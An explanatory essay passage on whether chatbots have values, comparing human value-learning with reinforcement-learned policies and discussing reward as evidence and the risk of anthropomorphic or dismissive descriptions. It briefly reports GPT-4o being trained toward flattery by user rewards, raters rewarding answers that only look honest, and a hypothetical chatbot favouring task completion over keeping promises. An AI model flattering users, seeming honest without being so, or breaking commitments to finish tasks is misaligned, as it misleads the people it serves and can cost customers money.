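### Are human values so different?

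The objection that a policy is "just a learned mapping" assumes that human values are something else. One speculative account, which combines neuroscience with ideas from machine learning, is that they are largely learned associations too. On this account, a child's brain learns concepts such as "cheating" by predicting what she will see and hear, including what people say, much as a language model learns from text. Approval, disapproval and other rewards then give those concepts good or bad associations, which spread to related concepts. Finally, she develops habits of thought and action around these concepts.

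Years later, a friend asks her to support a false insurance claim. She thinks of it as cheating, feels reluctant and refuses without calculating the consequences. The account would also explain why people contradict themselves, act against their stated values and change their minds under social influence. We would not expect any of this from someone maximising a fixed utility function. But other theories fit those facts too, and the details of how brains produce values remain uncertain.

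If people have something like a policy, they may also have something like a reward function. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), begins by pointing out that people treat things as valuable in several ways. The table adds a rough counterpart for each of these ways in the chatbot that refused to write the letter.

| Way of valuing | Example in a person | Nearest counterpart in the chatbot |
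|---|---|---|
| Choosing, or being disposed to choose | Turning down a share in a fraud | Refusing to write the letter |
| Evaluative attitudes | Believing that fraud is wrong | Disputed, as the theories above disagree |
| Evaluative representations the person need not be aware of | The brain's estimate of how good an outcome would be | Network activity that tracks harm or honesty |
| Being disposed to treat stimuli as valuable when learning | An innate response to food or injury | The reward model or program used in training |

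As the last row shows, a person's reward system is part of her, while the chatbot's reward model is separate software that the company runs during training. In Butlin's account, a person's reward system describes her most fundamental values, from which she learns the others. The policy, however, need not share the reward model's standard.

Butlin is unsure whether people have reward functions. Psychologists widely accept that people learn what to value through more than one system, and if these systems use different reward functions, no single one is the person's reward function. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of human choice. And if reward is just a signal in the brain, a person could have a highly rewarding life by having a machine stimulate their brain all day, though many philosophers would deny that this was a good life.

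### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, offers a way around this problem. In standard reinforcement learning, reward both updates the agent and defines what the agent should maximise. A common form of the update is

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, V(s) is the value estimated for the earlier situation and V(s′) for the later one. The agent adds δ to its earlier estimate. A mouse that hears an unfamiliar sound and then gets cheese worth 1 has a δ of 1, so it raises the sound's value from 0 to 1. The next time, the cheese is no surprise and δ is 0.

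It is hard to find anything in people that plays both of reward's roles. If reward consists of innate signals from things like food and pain, then science and love are only means to more of those signals. If it consists of achieving goals such as a mathematical proof or the happiness of one's children, we need to explain how people learned those goals. De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value. In his account, the mind aims at basic value and uses the signals to estimate it, much as we use signals from the retina to judge an object's distance without trying to obtain those signals.

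On this view, a person can discount a reward she knows is misleading. For example, she may want a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories. If she knows that pressing a button to stimulate her brain would produce false evidence, she has no reason to keep pressing it. Basic value need not be anything morally real. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Kurt, who pursues holiness and whose behaviour we could explain even if nothing were holy.

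This resembles Turner's view that reward changes a network without being the network's goal. But in the simplest training methods, the network can't judge the reward before it takes effect. When users rewarded GPT-4o for flattery, the training software adjusted the model's weights regardless of why they had rewarded it. By contrast, a person who learns that someone praised her only because she had flattered him can decide that the praise was worthless.

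People can't always correct the signal either. De Font-Reaulx notes that if the signal is systematically misleading, as when sweetness is treated as a sign of healthy food, ordinary learning won't arrive at the right values. Raters who keep rewarding answers that only look honest create a similar problem.

### What follows if human values are policy-like

If something like this is true of people, we can't conclude that a chatbot has no values just because its behaviour comes from training or because a network computes probabilities. A brain could be described in a similar way, and that wouldn't show that the person has no values.

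It doesn't follow that every policy has values. A network that produces gibberish has a policy, but attributing values to it predicts nothing. It also doesn't follow that a model trained on human text or choices has human values. People share bodily needs, remember what they did last year and revise their values after living with the consequences of their actions, whereas a released chatbot usually keeps the same weights however its advice turns out. Some of these differences could shrink as developers give agents longer memories and let them learn continually, so they are reasons to examine each system rather than proof that no policy could have human values.

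### Which inferences does the description invite?

"The chatbot values honesty" is harmless shorthand when everyone draws only conclusions they can check. An engineer may use it to mean that the chatbot refuses to write deceptive letters in a wide range of tests, including tests in which deception would help the user. If the chatbot fails a new test, she qualifies the statement. A list of prompts and probabilities would be harder to understand and no more accurate.

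The same words can mislead a bank manager who reads them in an advertisement. A human employee who valued honesty would probably refuse to write the fraudulent letter, recognise the customer when he came back the next day with a better story, warn a colleague, and feel bad if he fooled her. The manager may expect all of this from the chatbot and cancel the bank's other fraud checks. But the tests showed only that it would refuse to write the letter. The chatbot may have no memory of the first conversation and no way to contact anyone, and nobody knows whether it can feel bad.

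Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the mistake of seeing a humanlike mind in fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They note that even a verb such as "says" can make a chatbot sound like an intentional speaker. They recommend describing specific, demonstrated capacities rather than banning psychological words.

Denying that a policy has values can mislead people too. A manager who hears that a chatbot is "only a mapping" may conclude that it has no persistent tendencies worth testing, and give it control of customers' accounts. If it reliably favours finishing a task over keeping a promise, the customers could lose money whether or not that tendency counts as a value.
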